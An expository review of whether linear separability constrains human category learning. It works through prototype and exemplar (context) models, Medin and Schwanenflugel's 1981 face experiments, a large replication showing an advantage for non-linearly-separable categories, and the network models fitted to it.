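# Linear separability and whether it constrains human category learning

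## What linear separability is, and three ways it could constrain learning

Two categories are linearly separable (LS) if some weighted sum of an item's features, compared with a threshold, sorts every item correctly, and non-linearly separable (NLS) if no choice of weights and threshold does. The idea comes from geometry, and computer scientists have long used it to describe what the simplest neural networks can learn. Psychologists took it up because some theories of concepts imply that people should find LS categories easier. In *Linear separability in classification learning*, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) reported four experiments that found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on how people classify. Later experiments have had mixed results, and part of the disagreement is about what "constraint" means.

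### A weighted sum and a threshold

*Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty* (Rosedahl and Ashby, 2022) uses an example with four squares, one for each combination of size (large or small) and color (red or green). Category A contains only the large red square. If a square gets one point for being large and one for being red, the large red square scores 2, the large green and small red squares score 1 each, and the small green square scores 0. A threshold of 1.5 then classifies all four correctly.

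In this case the two features happen to carry equal weight. In general each feature has its own weight, which may be zero or negative, and an item belongs to category A if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

or, for short, w·x > t. Here x is the list of the item's feature values, w is the list of weights and t is the threshold. Items that fail the inequality belong to category B.

On a graph with size on the horizontal axis and colour on the vertical axis, the four squares sit at the corners of a larger square. The boundary is the straight line of points that score exactly 1.5. It slants across the top right corner and separates the large red square from the other three. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. The weights determine which way the boundary faces, and the threshold then determines its position.

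The features can also be measurements. *Perceptrons*, a set of lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, has an example with two members, (3, 4) and (6, 1), and two non-members, (4, 1) and (1, 2). The two numbers add up to 7 for each member and to 5 and 3 for the non-members, so the line x₁ + x₂ = 6 separates the members from the non-members.

A perceptron, the artificial neuron that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957, applies this kind of rule. It starts with arbitrary weights, and after each mistake, training adjusts the weights and the threshold towards the right answer. The mistakes eventually stop if the categories are LS, but continue indefinitely if they are NLS. On a set of four LS points much like the one above, training took nine passes to eliminate the mistakes.

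### Exclusive-or

The simplest categories that a perceptron cannot learn follow the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, under which an item belongs if it has exactly one of two features. Middlesex University's *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins*, a page on classic experiments from 1961, gives an example with black squares and white triangles in one category and white squares and black triangles in the other.

No weighted sum can sort XOR. In the example of the coloured squares from earlier, suppose category A contains the large green square, (1, 0), and the small red one, (0, 1), while category B contains the large red square, (1, 1), and the small green one, (0, 0). In each category, the features of the two squares add up to (1, 1), so for any weights, the two A scores and the two B scores have the same total, w₁ + w₂. But if a rule correctly put squares scoring above t in A and the rest in B, the A scores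 would total more than 2t and the B scores at most 2t, so the totals could not be equal. Swapping the categories leads to the same contradiction.

The same proof works for larger problems. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) taught people categories of six-letter nonsense words such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", with two possible letters in each position. Each of their NLS categories contained a pair of words with no letter in common. Such a pair contains both possible letters in every position, so under any linear rule the pair in one category has the same total score as the pair in the other. No linear rule can therefore separate the categories.

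XOR is peculiar because neither feature is useful alone. Half the A squares are large, and so are half the B squares. In *Linear Separation and Learning*, Minsky and Papert (1968) describe a case of this kind, in which each feature alone predicts the category no better than chance but the two together determine it. Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne (1995) say in *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure* that a learner has to notice how the two cues go together within each category.

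A learner who did notice the combination could treat it as a third feature, with the value 1 if a square is both large and red and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 would then sort XOR perfectly. Whether categories are LS or NLS therefore depends on the list of features used to describe them.

### Rules on one feature, convexity and clustering

Linear separability is easy to confuse with several related ideas, the closest being a rule on a single feature, such as "red things go in A". Such a rule is a special case of linear separability, in which every feature except colour has a weight of zero and the boundary runs at right angles to the colour axis. People learn these categories quickly, but Rosedahl and Ashby note that they learn other linearly separable categories much more slowly. Linear separability alone is therefore a poor guide to how long someone will need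 to learn two categories.

A single region is convex if every point on the straight line between any two of its members is also a member. A weighted sum with a threshold always cuts the space into two convex halves, but many convex categories need more than one cut. For example, "medium-sized" is convex because anything between two medium sizes is also medium, but no single threshold on size can separate medium things from both smaller and larger ones. More generally, a convex region is what remains after any number of linear cuts, possibly infinitely many (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*).

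The category "large and red" is LS when there are only four squares to sort, but NLS when size and colour vary continuously. Members must then exceed one cut-off on size and another on colour, so the category occupies a convex corner of the space. A very red square just under the size cut-off and a very large square just under the colour cut-off both fall outside this corner, but a square halfway between them falls inside it, so no straight line can separate members from non-members. A finite set of items is LS exactly when the smallest convex region around one category does not touch the smallest convex region around the other. In XOR, those regions are the two diagonals of a square, which cross in the middle.

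Tight clustering is also distinct from linear separability. It is commonly measured by the structure ratio, which is the average similarity within categories divided by the average similarity between them. According to Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, a ratio of 1 means that items resemble their own category no more than the other one, and a ratio of 2 indicates strong family resemblance. Categories can have the same ratio and differ in linear separability. Smith and Minda built an LS pair and an NLS pair from their nonsense words, and in both pairs words shared on average 3.88 of their six letters within a category and 2.12 between categories, a ratio of 1.83. Clustering can also change while linear separability stays the same. If two LS categories on either side of a line are both stretched parallel to it, their members become less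 alike on average, but the same line still separates them.

People may well find tightly clustered categories easier to learn whether or not a line divides them. An experimenter who compares a compact, linearly separable pair of categories with a spread-out pair that is not linearly separable therefore cannot tell whether compactness or separability caused any difference in learning.

### How a category-learning experiment runs

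Most of the evidence comes from one kind of laboratory task. Levering and colleagues used a typical version. Each item was a square or a triangle, large or small, and black or white. On each trial, a participant saw one item and had to say whether it belonged to category "Alpha" or "Beta". Participants had to guess at first because nobody had told them what the categories were. After each answer, the participant learned the correct category, and the next item appeared.

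Each category contained three shapes, and participants trained for 25 blocks, each a run through all six shapes. They then took a test without feedback, in which they also classified two new shapes and rated how typical each shape was of its category. Each participant learned either an LS or an NLS pair of categories. The experimenters varied which physical features filled each role in the design so that a striking colour or shape could not favour one group.

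Experimenters usually measure difficulty by the proportion of correct answers in each block or by the total number of errors. Some stop training when a participant reaches a criterion, which for Medin and Schwanenflugel was two blocks in a row without an error. Levering and colleagues chose not to use a criterion, because a participant can reach one through lucky guesses without having learned the categories.

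Other versions of the task follow the same basic procedure. Smith and Minda showed 14 nonsense words per block for 28 blocks, and played a whoop after a correct answer and a buzz after a wrong one. Rosedahl and Ashby used striped disks whose bars varied continuously in width and tilt, and each participant classified 600 of them. People could memorise the answers for six repeated shapes, but that is much harder with hundreds of slightly different disks, so the choice of materials may affect which strategy people use.

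### What "constraint" could mean

The strongest possible constraint would be that people cannot learn NLS categories at all. Like a perceptron trained on such a category, they would keep correcting mistakes forever. A single person who masters an NLS category is enough to refute this, and Levering and colleagues point out that people do master XOR, sometimes quite quickly. Partial success would not refute it, because a straight line can classify three of the four XOR items correctly. A learner stuck at 75% could therefore still be using only a weighted sum.

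A milder claim is that people can learn NLS categories but take longer to learn them than LS categories, other things being equal. In the 1961 experiments of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, people learned an XOR category with one irrelevant feature added more easily than an LS category whose members had at least two of three features. However, the XOR rule depends on two features and the two-out-of-three rule on three, and Waldmann and colleagues observe that categories generally get harder as the number of relevant features goes up. The comparison shows that other factors can outweigh linear separability. Testing whether linear separability has any effect of its own requires matching the categories on everything else that might matter, and researchers disagree about what that includes. Rosedahl and Ashby cite studies in which NLS categories were easier, studies in which they were harder, and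 studies that found no difference.

The constraint may also lie in how people start learning. They might begin by adding up the evidence from each feature, as a linear rule does, and try something else only after repeated feedback that they are wrong. This could be true even if people made the same number of errors overall on LS and NLS categories. To test it, researchers can examine which items people get wrong in the early blocks, because a linear strategy would lead to mistakes on some items and not on others.

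Smith and Minda looked for such a pattern by dividing the training into 56-trial blocks and fitting two models to each participant's answers in each block. The prototype model compares an item with the typical member of each category by adding up matching features, while the exemplar model compares it with the remembered members. When the categories were large and well separated, the prototype model fit early learning better, but its advantage faded with practice. When the categories were small and poorly separated, the exemplar model fit better almost from the beginning. So people seem to start with a linear strategy under some conditions, and an experiment that reports only total errors, or only final performance, could easily miss this.

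The same question is now relevant to artificial neural networks. Researchers often look for a concept inside a network by training a linear classifier on the activations of its units. Tětková and colleagues describe a well-known scheme for image networks, which trains the classifier to separate pictures of a concept from random pictures and takes the result as the concept's direction. The method suits concepts that a weighted sum of activations can pick out, at least roughly. If people's concepts do not have to be linearly separable, the concepts this method finds may not be the ones people would find easy to learn.

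## Two theories with opposite predictions: prototypes and remembered examples

Psychologists became interested in linear separability because they disagreed about what people store when they learn a concept. An older view held that people store a definition, a set of features that all members and only members have. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that most everyday concepts have no such definition. Flying is characteristic of birds, for instance, but penguins do not fly. One alternative was that people store a prototype, a summary of what members are typically like. Another was that they remember individual examples, as Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*.

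The evidence for prototypes looked strong at the time. In a typical experiment, people learned to sort variations on a prototype, such as an arrangement of dots, and saw the prototype itself only later. They classified it about as quickly and accurately as the training items, and better than other new items. After several days, their accuracy had dropped more on the training items than on the prototype. These results suggested that people had averaged the items during training and remembered the average.

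### The boundary of a prototype model

A prototype model puts an item in the category with the nearer prototype. Let a and b be the prototypes of categories A and B, usually the averages of their members, and let x be the item. The item belongs to A if its squared distance to a is the smaller one:

|x − a|² < |x − b|²

Multiplying out both sides gives

|x|² − 2a·x + |a|² < |x|² − 2b·x + |b|²

The term |x|² cancels. It was the only term containing squares of the item's features, so what remains is linear:

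2(a − b)·x > |a|² − |b|²

This compares a weighted sum, with weights w = 2(a − b), to a threshold t = |a|² − |b|². The boundary bisects the line between the two prototypes at right angles.

In the Harvey Mudd slides' example, the members (3, 4) and (6, 1) have the average (4.5, 2.5), and the non-members (4, 1) and (1, 2) have the average (2.5, 1.5). The rule then simplifies to 2x₁ + x₂ > 9. It classifies three of the points correctly, but (4, 1) scores exactly 9 because it is equally far from both prototypes. A prototype model can therefore fail to separate an LS pair of categories, since it uses one particular line and the categories may need a different one. Medin and Schaffer describe a more flexible version that allows for selective attention by giving some features more weight than others. If squared differences on the second feature count double, the rule becomes x₁ + x₂ > 5.5, which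 classifies all four points correctly.

No such weighting helps with XOR, because both categories have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and the model can only guess.

The straight boundary depends on measuring distance in the same way for both categories. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, point out that the boundary can curve if the model also accounts for how widely each category's members vary. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, repeat a well-known example of why this variation matters. Watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. The prediction that people should find LS categories easier comes from simple prototype models, which ignore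 this variation.

### Other models that add up evidence

Prototype models belong to a larger family that Medin and Schaffer call independent-cue models. In these models, each feature provides evidence about the category regardless of the other features, and the learner adds up the evidence. One version uses how well each feature value predicts the category, and another uses how often each value has occurred in each category. Because all these models rely on a weighted sum, they imply that linearly separable (LS) categories should be easier to learn.

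The family even includes an average-distance model, in which people remember every example. A person compares a new item with all the remembered members of each category and picks the category with the smaller average distance. For features with two values, distance is the number of mismatches, perhaps weighted, so each feature still contributes separately to the total. In XOR, the item (1, 0) has no mismatches with itself and two with (0, 1), the other member of its category, for an average of one. It has one mismatch with each member of the other category, so that average is also one, and the model predicts that people can only guess, as the prototype model does.

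People who sort items by adding up evidence might also memorise a few difficult ones. Medin and Schaffer allowed for this by giving the independent-cue model an extra term for memory of specific training items. With that term, the model can learn NLS categories, but it still predicts that people will struggle with the items that the summed evidence misclassifies, so NLS categories should be harder to learn.

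### The context model

Medin and Schaffer's context model grew out of research on discrimination learning. In one standard problem, the learner must go right if the stimuli are white and left if they are black. White, black, left and right are each followed by a reward half the time, so the problem has the same structure as XOR. Kenneth Spence's 1936 theory, which treated these components independently, could not explain how learners solve it. In 1975, Medin proposed that learners store a cue together with its context and need both to retrieve what followed. Medin and Schaffer applied this idea to categories in their 1978 paper.

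According to the context model, people store examples along with their category labels, and a new item brings similar examples to mind. The model calculates the similarity between two items by multiplying together one factor for each feature. The factor is 1 if the feature matches and between 0 and 1 if it doesn't. If every mismatch has the same factor s, items that differ in n features have similarity sⁿ. With s = 0.3, items that differ in one, two or three features have similarities of 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027, respectively.

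Medin and Schaffer use the example of a mannequin to explain why they multiply similarities instead of adding them. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody takes it for one. If the similarities were added, the many resemblances could outweigh the one important difference, whereas multiplying by a factor close to zero for being inanimate makes the overall similarity very low.

The model then adds up the similarities within each category. If S_A is the total similarity of item x to the remembered members of A, and S_B is its total similarity to those of B, the probability of answering A is

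P(A | x) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

The factors can differ between features. Paying attention to a feature lowers its factor, so a mismatch on it matters more. Forgetting raises the factors and makes items easier to confuse.

Robert Nosofsky later extended the model to features that vary continuously. In the version he uses in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, items are points in a psychological space, where items judged less alike are farther apart, and similarity falls exponentially with distance. Attention weights stretch the space along some dimensions and compress it along others, as Wills explains in *Models of Categorization*. If distance is the sum of the differences on each dimension, similarity is a product with one factor per dimension, as in Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

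### Exclusive-or in the context model

Suppose a person remembers all four XOR items and sees (1, 0), which belongs to A. Its similarity to itself is 1, and its similarity to (0, 1) is s² because both features differ. Each of the B items, (1, 1) and (0, 0), differs from it in one feature and so has similarity s. The chance of a correct answer is therefore

(1 + s²) / (1 + s² + 2s) = (1 + s²) / (1 + s)²

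The other three items give the same result by symmetry. At s = 0.3 the probability is 1.09/1.69, or about 0.645. It rises to about 0.83 at s = 0.1 and falls to about 0.56 at s = 0.5. It is above one half for every s below 1, because twice the numerator exceeds the denominator by (1 − s)².

The context model can thus learn XOR without a rule or a combined feature, although it needs a low s to do well. Medin and Schaffer acknowledge they had not worked out how people acquire and store the examples, so the calculation does not show how fast people should learn XOR.

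The model succeeds because it stores several remembered points per category and multiplies similarity across features. The average-distance model also stores remembered points, but it fails on XOR because it adds up mismatches. Multiplying would not help a model with a single prototype per category. An item with one mismatch to prototype a and two to prototype b would have similarities s and s², and s is always larger, so the model would choose the same category as one that counted mismatches. Extra points produce a curved boundary only if similarity falls off in the right way, so Zubek and Kuncheva's statement that the two theories differ only in how many points represent a category is true of the stored representations but leaves out the similarity rule.

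### Why a few close neighbours count for more

Multiplication also changes which items should be easy. Suppose an item has two companions in its category. If one differs from it in a single feature and the other in three, their total similarity to the item is s + s³. If both differ in two features, the total is 2s². The average number of mismatches is two either way, so the two arrangements are equivalent in an independent-cue model. In the context model, the first always gives the higher total, because s + s³ − 2s² = s(1 − s)², which is positive. At s = 0.3 the totals are 0.327 and 0.18, so one very similar companion helps more than two moderately similar ones. For the same reason, one very similar item in the wrong category can make an item much harder to classify.

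Medin and Schaffer tested this difference. Their first experiment used NLS categories, but they recognised the objection that people might add up evidence only when doing so works, so their second used LS categories. The items were shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. With each feature written as 1 or 0, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111. The item 1110 shares three features with it and 1010 shares only two, so an independent-cue model implies that 1110 should be at least as easy to learn as 1010.

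Comparing items with remembered examples leads to the opposite prediction, that 1010 should be easier to learn than 1110. The item 1010 differs by one feature from two members of its own category and from none in the other category. The item 1110 differs by one feature from one member of its own category and from two in the other. With s = 0.3 for every feature, the context model answers correctly 85% of the time for 1010 and 71% for 1110. The 32 participants made an average of 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110.

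The result was less clear when Medin and Schaffer replaced the shapes with schematic faces. Participants averaged 4.2 errors on the face coded 1010 and 5.5 on the one coded 1110, but the difference was statistically reliable only among the 14 of 32 who mastered the categories. In both experiments, tests after training showed no reliable difference between the two items. The context model fitted the data better overall, though often by a small margin.

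It is also uncertain how far the result generalises. According to Zubek and Kuncheva, Smith and Minda objected in 2000 that more than 30 experiments had used this structure, which has only nine training items and is unusually hard to learn. In one of them, only 36 of 96 participants managed a single error-free run in 32 attempts. Such conditions may encourage people to memorise items, which would favour the exemplar model.

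### Typical items without a stored prototype

People classify prototypes easily, even ones they have never seen. The context model can explain this without assuming that people store the prototype itself. A prototype usually closely resembles many remembered members of its own category and few of the other, so its total similarity to the members of the right category is high.

Nosofsky applied this reasoning to an experiment from 1977 in which people learned to sort descriptions of club members by age, education and marital status. Participants were most confident in classifying each club's typical description, which they had never seen. But when judging which descriptions they had seen before, they were most confident about ones the experimenters had shown them often. Other researchers took this as a sign that people store both examples and an abstract summary.

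Nosofsky reproduced the pattern with a model that used only remembered examples and one adjustable parameter. The typical description for one club differed in one feature from three of the club's frequently shown members, and in two features from the corresponding members of the other club. Each of those frequently shown members was one feature away from two members of the other club. The model assigned the typical description to the right club with probability 0.865, compared with 0.78 for the frequently shown ones. For recognition, Nosofsky assumed that people rely on a description's total similarity to everything they remember, regardless of category. The frequently shown descriptions have higher total similarity because they match stored examples exactly.

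Forgetting can produce the other classic result. As forgetting raises the mismatch factors, a trained item still matches its own stored copy, but it becomes easier to confuse with similar items in the other category. The prototype has few such neighbours, so its classification is less affected. People may also be able to describe an average they never stored. In *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, Hintzman (1986) simulated a memory that keeps a separate trace of every experience. Given a category's name, the model activated all the relevant traces together, and their combined content was a prototype.

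Good performance on typical items is therefore weak evidence for either theory. Categories that are not linearly separable offer a better test, but success on them counts against a single prototype with a straight boundary, not against every kind of summary. Some models represent a category by several prototypes, each summarising a cluster of members. With two clusters per category, such a model can learn XOR. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that one of these models includes the context model as a special case, in which every cluster holds a single example. People may also use both prototypes and remembered examples. *How do we generalize?* (2021), a review, describes evidence that the two can develop in parallel in the brain.

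The sharpest test compares a pair of linearly separable (LS) categories with a pair of non-linearly separable (NLS) categories, matched on average similarity both within and between categories. If the NLS pair has more near-identical items within each category and fewer across the boundary, independent-cue models predict that it will be harder to learn, while the context model predicts that it will be easier. Medin and Schwanenflugel used a matched comparison of this kind to test these opposing predictions.

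## Medin and Schwanenflugel's matched comparison and its replication

Medin and Schwanenflugel reported four experiments in 1981, but only the last two compared categories with equal average similarity. The first two used geometric shapes and left similarity partly uncontrolled. In Experiment 2, people learning non-linearly separable (NLS) categories made significantly fewer errors than people learning linearly separable (LS) ones, the opposite of what prototype models predict. But Levering and colleagues, who later repeated part of the series, point out that the NLS categories also had a higher structure ratio. This means they were more coherent, which alone could have made them easier to learn.

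Experiments 3 and 4 removed this difference by using LS and NLS categories with the same average similarity within and between categories. Both experiments used photographs of faces instead of shapes.

### Experiment 3: four features

Gluck, Bower and Hee (1989), in *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning*, write out the categories of Experiment 3, with each of four features coded as 1 or 0:

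- LS: A = 0111, 1110, 1001 and B = 1000, 0001, 0110
- NLS: A = 1100, 0011, 1111 and B = 0000, 0101, 1010

In the LS pair, the second feature is irrelevant. Among the other three, every A item has two 1s and every B item has one. In the NLS pair, A contains the exact opposites 1100 and 0011, and B contains the exact opposites 0101 and 1010. As with Smith and Minda's nonsense words, such opposites rule out any linear rule.

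In both structures, members of the same category share 1.33 features on average, and members of different categories share 1.78. But the LS structure has four pairs of items, such as 1001 and 1000, that share three of their four features yet belong to different categories, while the NLS structure has no such pairs. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by s = 0.3, the context model predicts an average accuracy of 70% on the LS items and 82% on the NLS items.

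Gluck and colleagues write that people learned the NLS categories more easily, and they reproduce error curves in which the LS group learns more slowly. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024), which uses a four-feature pair from the 1981 paper to test a model, also treats the NLS categories as easier for people. But Levering and colleagues write that the difference in errors was not statistically significant. These accounts are compatible if the NLS group did better by a margin that chance could explain.

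### Experiment 4: six faces divided in two ways

Experiment 4 had a simpler design, and it is the one that Levering and colleagues later repeated. The faces differed in hair colour (dark or light), hair length (long or short) and smile (closed or open). Three such features allow eight combinations. The experiment left out 000 and 111 and divided the other six into categories of three:

- LS: A = 100, 010, 001 and B = 011, 101, 110
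- NLS: A = 001, 011, 100 and B = 110, 010, 101

In the LS structure, every A item has one 1 and every B item has two, so a sum with equal weights and a threshold of 1.5 separates the categories. In the NLS structure, each category again contains a pair of opposites, 011 and 100 in A and 010 and 101 in B, so no weighted sum can separate the categories.

A weighted sum can still sort most of the six NLS items correctly. Any single feature sorts four, and weights of 1, −2 and 3 with a threshold of 0 sort five, missing only 101. Someone using only linear rules could therefore score 83% on the NLS categories, so a lower score does not prove that anyone learned them.

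The two structures match in the average number of features that items share, both within and between categories. In the LS structure, any two members of the same category share exactly one feature. In NLS category A, 001 and 011 share two, 001 and 100 share one, and 011 and 100 share none, so the average is also one. Category B has the same pattern. In both structures, the nine pairs of items from different categories share 12 features in total, an average of 1.33.

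Levering and colleagues give both structures a ratio of 1.25. That figure includes each item's match with itself, which raises the average within categories from 1 to 1.67. Without the self-matches the ratio is 0.75, so an item has more in common, on average, with members of the other category than with the other members of its own. The categories are poorly separated by either count. Smith and Minda's nonsense words, by comparison, had a ratio of 1.83.

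The structures differ in how many close pairs, those that share two of three features, fall within and between categories. The LS structure has none within and six between, while the NLS structure has two within and four between.

### What the two theories predict

A prototype model sorts all six LS items correctly. In the NLS structure, the most typical items are 001 for A and 110 for B, because they have the most common value in their category on every feature. The item 100 belongs to A but shares two features with 110 and only one with 001. Likewise, 101 belongs to B but is closer to 001. These two are the exception items, and a prototype model without selective attention puts both in the wrong category.

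For the context model, the calculation uses the rule from Medin and Schaffer: similarity to the item's own category, divided by similarity to all the remembered items. Each LS item has a similarity of 1 to itself and s² to each of its two companions. In the other category, two items differ from it in one feature and the third differs in all three. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

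(1 + 2s²) / (1 + 2s² + 2s + s³)

which is about 0.65 at s = 0.3. The same method gives the NLS predictions:

| Items | Features shared with the two companions | Features shared with the three items of the other category | Predicted proportion correct at s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six LS items | 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.65 |
| NLS typical items, 001 and 110 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.77 |
| NLS intermediate items, 011 and 010 | 2, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.73 |
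| NLS exception items, 100 and 101 | 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.62 |

The NLS average is 0.71, so exemplar theory predicts an NLS advantage. This prediction does not depend on the choice of s. Every item has the same total similarity to the full set of six, so predicted accuracy depends only on an item's similarity to its own category, which is 1 + 2s² in the LS structure and averages 1 + ⅔(s + s² + s³) in the NLS structure. The NLS similarity is larger by ⅔s(1 − s)², which is positive for every s between 0 and 1.

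The predicted advantage is small, however. If all three features have the same s, it never exceeds six percentage points. An experiment would need many participants to detect it.

Both theories predict that the exception items will be the hardest NLS items. A prototype model predicts that people will keep getting them wrong despite practice. The context model predicts that accuracy will be at or just under one half while s is above about 0.62, and will improve steadily as s falls below that.

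### The result in 1981

Sixteen people learned each structure. Training lasted 18 blocks (108 faces) or until a participant completed two consecutive blocks without an error. The photographs changed from block to block, so nobody saw the same picture twice. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz's poster on the replication, *Linear separability and human category learning*, reports an average of 39.5 errors in the LS group and 38 in the NLS group. The difference was not statistically reliable. Guessing throughout would have produced about 54 errors.

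Prototype models had predicted a clear advantage for linearly separable categories, but participants showed no sign of one. The result became a standard test for models of category learning. Critics used it, for example, against ordinary neural networks trained by backpropagation, which they said were too sensitive to linear boundaries.

The experiment was weak support for the amount of theory based on it. Only 11 of the 32 participants reached the criterion. The NLS group was right 65% of the time overall, and someone who attended to hair colour alone would have scored about 67%. As Levering and colleagues acknowledge, the NLS learners may have been applying an imperfect linear rule. In that case, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether people are limited to linear rules.

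The faces were also a problem, because hair colour and hair length belong to the same part of the face, and people tend to see a mouth as part of the whole face instead of as a separate feature. The models assume that people perceive three separate features that stay the same from one trial to the next. If people perceived the faces differently, the counts of shared features may not describe the similarities they saw.

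### The replication

For their replication, Levering and colleagues kept the category structures of Experiment 4 but changed most of the rest. They replaced the faces with simple geometric shapes and trained people for 25 blocks instead of 18. They recruited 270 students, 144 for the linearly separable categories and 126 for the categories that were not linearly separable.

The NLS group did better, averaging 80.6% correct during training against 74.5% for the LS group, and the gap stayed about the same across training blocks. On the trained items in the final test, the NLS group scored 92.3% and the LS group 83.8%. Levering and colleagues estimate that an experiment as small as the original would have had only a 26.5% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The null result in 1981 was therefore likely even if the NLS advantage existed. Levering and colleagues had found the same advantage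 in the sample on their poster (69 LS and 56 NLS learners), though some of those learners may also be in the larger study.

The gap in training is close to what the context model predicts. With s set at 0.18, the model matches the LS group's accuracy of 74% and predicts 80% for the NLS group. This check is rough because it uses a single value of s for all 25 blocks, and s would have fallen as people learned. The model fits the test scores less well. A value of about 0.1 reproduces the LS group's score but predicts 88% for the NLS group, which scored 92.3%.

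### Who finds the exceptions hard

During training, the NLS group classified the exception items correctly 75.5% of the time and the other four items 83.2% of the time. By the test, the difference was no longer reliable. Of 126 participants, 18 made at least one mistake on an exception item at test, and only three put both in the wrong category, as a linear boundary between the prototypes would. These test results are stronger evidence against a strict linear constraint than the average training scores, which a good linear rule could have produced.

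The item accuracies are not enough to tell how people learned the exceptions. People might have compared items with remembered examples, formed a prototype and memorised the two items that did not fit it, or used a rule on one feature and memorised the items it misclassified. Each one-feature rule misclassifies two items. Across the three possible rules, four of the six misclassifications involve exception items and none involve typical items. Averaged over a group, all three strategies would therefore make the exceptions hardest and the typical items easiest.

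Levering and colleagues looked for the one-feature strategy in the 88 participants who had clearly done worse on the exception items, and found that 56 made errors consistent with it. Thirty-three of these fitted a rule on the third feature, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two. People had no reason to favour the third feature, since the experimenters had varied which physical feature was assigned to each position. Some of the 33 were probably using prototypes or remembered examples instead, which would produce the same errors because the exceptions to a rule on the third feature are exactly 100 and 101.

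A minority of 28 participants showed the reverse pattern, doing better on the exception items than on the rest, which no standard theory predicts. Levering and colleagues placed them in a group of 38 with others who found the exceptions no harder than the rest. This group was less accurate on the other four items, and at test did not rate any kind of item as more typical than another. The proposed explanation is that they memorised shapes one at a time, with no sense of the category as a whole, and happened to start with the exceptions.

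The evidence for a distinct type of learner is weak. Levering and colleagues report that the differences between participants' scores on exceptions and on other items were normally distributed, with no separate cluster. A normal distribution with the mean and spread implied by their figures would put about 35 of the 126 participants above zero, somewhat more than the 28 they found. The flat typicality ratings are more suggestive, but they come from a small group.

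### Which models reproduce the advantage

Levering and colleagues fitted four models to the average learning curves. One of them, ALCOVE, which John Kruschke published in 1992, is a neural-network version of the exemplar model. It has one unit for each training item, and a new item activates a unit more strongly the more it resembles that unit's training item. Learned weights connect the units to the two categories. After each answer, the network adjusts these weights and the attention it gives to each feature to reduce its error.

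The second model was a prototype version of ALCOVE. It used the same similarity rule and adjustable attention as the first, but had only one unit per category, placed at the category's average or most common feature values. Any difference between the two models must therefore come from what they store.

SUSTAIN, from 2004, falls between them. It groups similar items into clusters and creates a new cluster when an item is unexpected, so a category can end up with one cluster, several, or one for every item. The fourth model, DIVA, which Kurtz had designed, learns to compress and reconstruct the features of each category's items, and it assigns an item to the category whose reconstruction is more accurate. Unlike the other models, it does not compare items with stored points.

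ALCOVE, SUSTAIN and DIVA all reproduced the NLS advantage. The prototype version of ALCOVE learned the LS categories but failed to learn the NLS ones. Each model had four adjustable parameters, so a good fit at the best settings might be weak evidence for the model. Levering and colleagues therefore ran every model across a wide range of settings. None of the three successful models predicted an LS advantage at any setting. The prototype version never predicted an NLS advantage, and at most settings it predicted no difference because it learned neither structure.

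The successful models explain the result in different ways. In ALCOVE, as in the context model, close neighbours in the same category make an item easier to learn, and close neighbours in the other category make it harder. SUSTAIN can put 110 and 010 in one cluster because they agree on the last two features, and no item in the other category has that combination. In the LS structure, two items in the same category agree on only one feature, and a cluster based on that feature also includes an item from the other category. The LS categories are harder for DIVA because items that share a feature differ on all the others, which makes them difficult to compress in similar ways.

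The NLS advantage counts against a single prototype per category, but it doesn't prove that people store only individual examples, because SUSTAIN and DIVA, which also fit the results, form summaries of what they have seen. The fits also don't show which of the three models is right, since all three match the averages, and the averages mix people who may have learned in different ways. Some researchers attribute the advantage to the shorter logical rule that describes the NLS categories, rather than to similarity.

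Gluck and colleagues had already found, with the four-feature categories of Experiment 3, that a model can learn NLS categories and still predict the wrong order of difficulty. They used a network with a single layer of weights, which changes each weight in proportion to the error in its answer. With one input for each feature value, the network computes a weighted sum and never masters the NLS categories. Adding inputs for every pair of feature values, such as "small and white", let the network learn both structures, the NLS one faster. Adding an input for each complete item also let it learn both, but it learned the LS one faster, unlike people.

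The difference comes from how each network measures similarity. In the network with inputs for pairs of features, two items that share one, two or three features have one, three or six active inputs in common. An item's average overlap with two companions is therefore 3.5 if it shares three features with one and one with the other, but 3 if it shares two with each. Close neighbours count for more, as in the context model. An input for a complete item is active only when that item appears, so it adds nothing to the overlap between different items. A network with these inputs can memorise the exceptions, but otherwise it adds up features one by one.

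### Six items and the worry about memorising

Six shapes are few enough to memorize, and several critics have argued that such experiments measure memory for individual items more than category learning. Smith, Murray and Minda (1997) object in *Straight talk about linear separability* that earlier studies mostly used poorly separated categories with few members, and they report signs of a stronger linear constraint in larger, better separated ones.

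Levering and colleagues reply that pure memorising cannot explain their results. If people learned each shape's label with no influence from the other shapes, the LS and NLS structures would be equally hard, since each has six shapes, three with each label. Such all-or-none memorising could account for the lack of a difference in 1981, but it does not predict an NLS advantage or explain why most people found the same items hard.

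The reply counts only against that form of memorising. In exemplar models, people remember individual items, and differences in difficulty arise because they confuse similar ones. The replication is compatible with the idea that a small set of shapes encourages people to learn this way, and that they would learn differently with a larger set.

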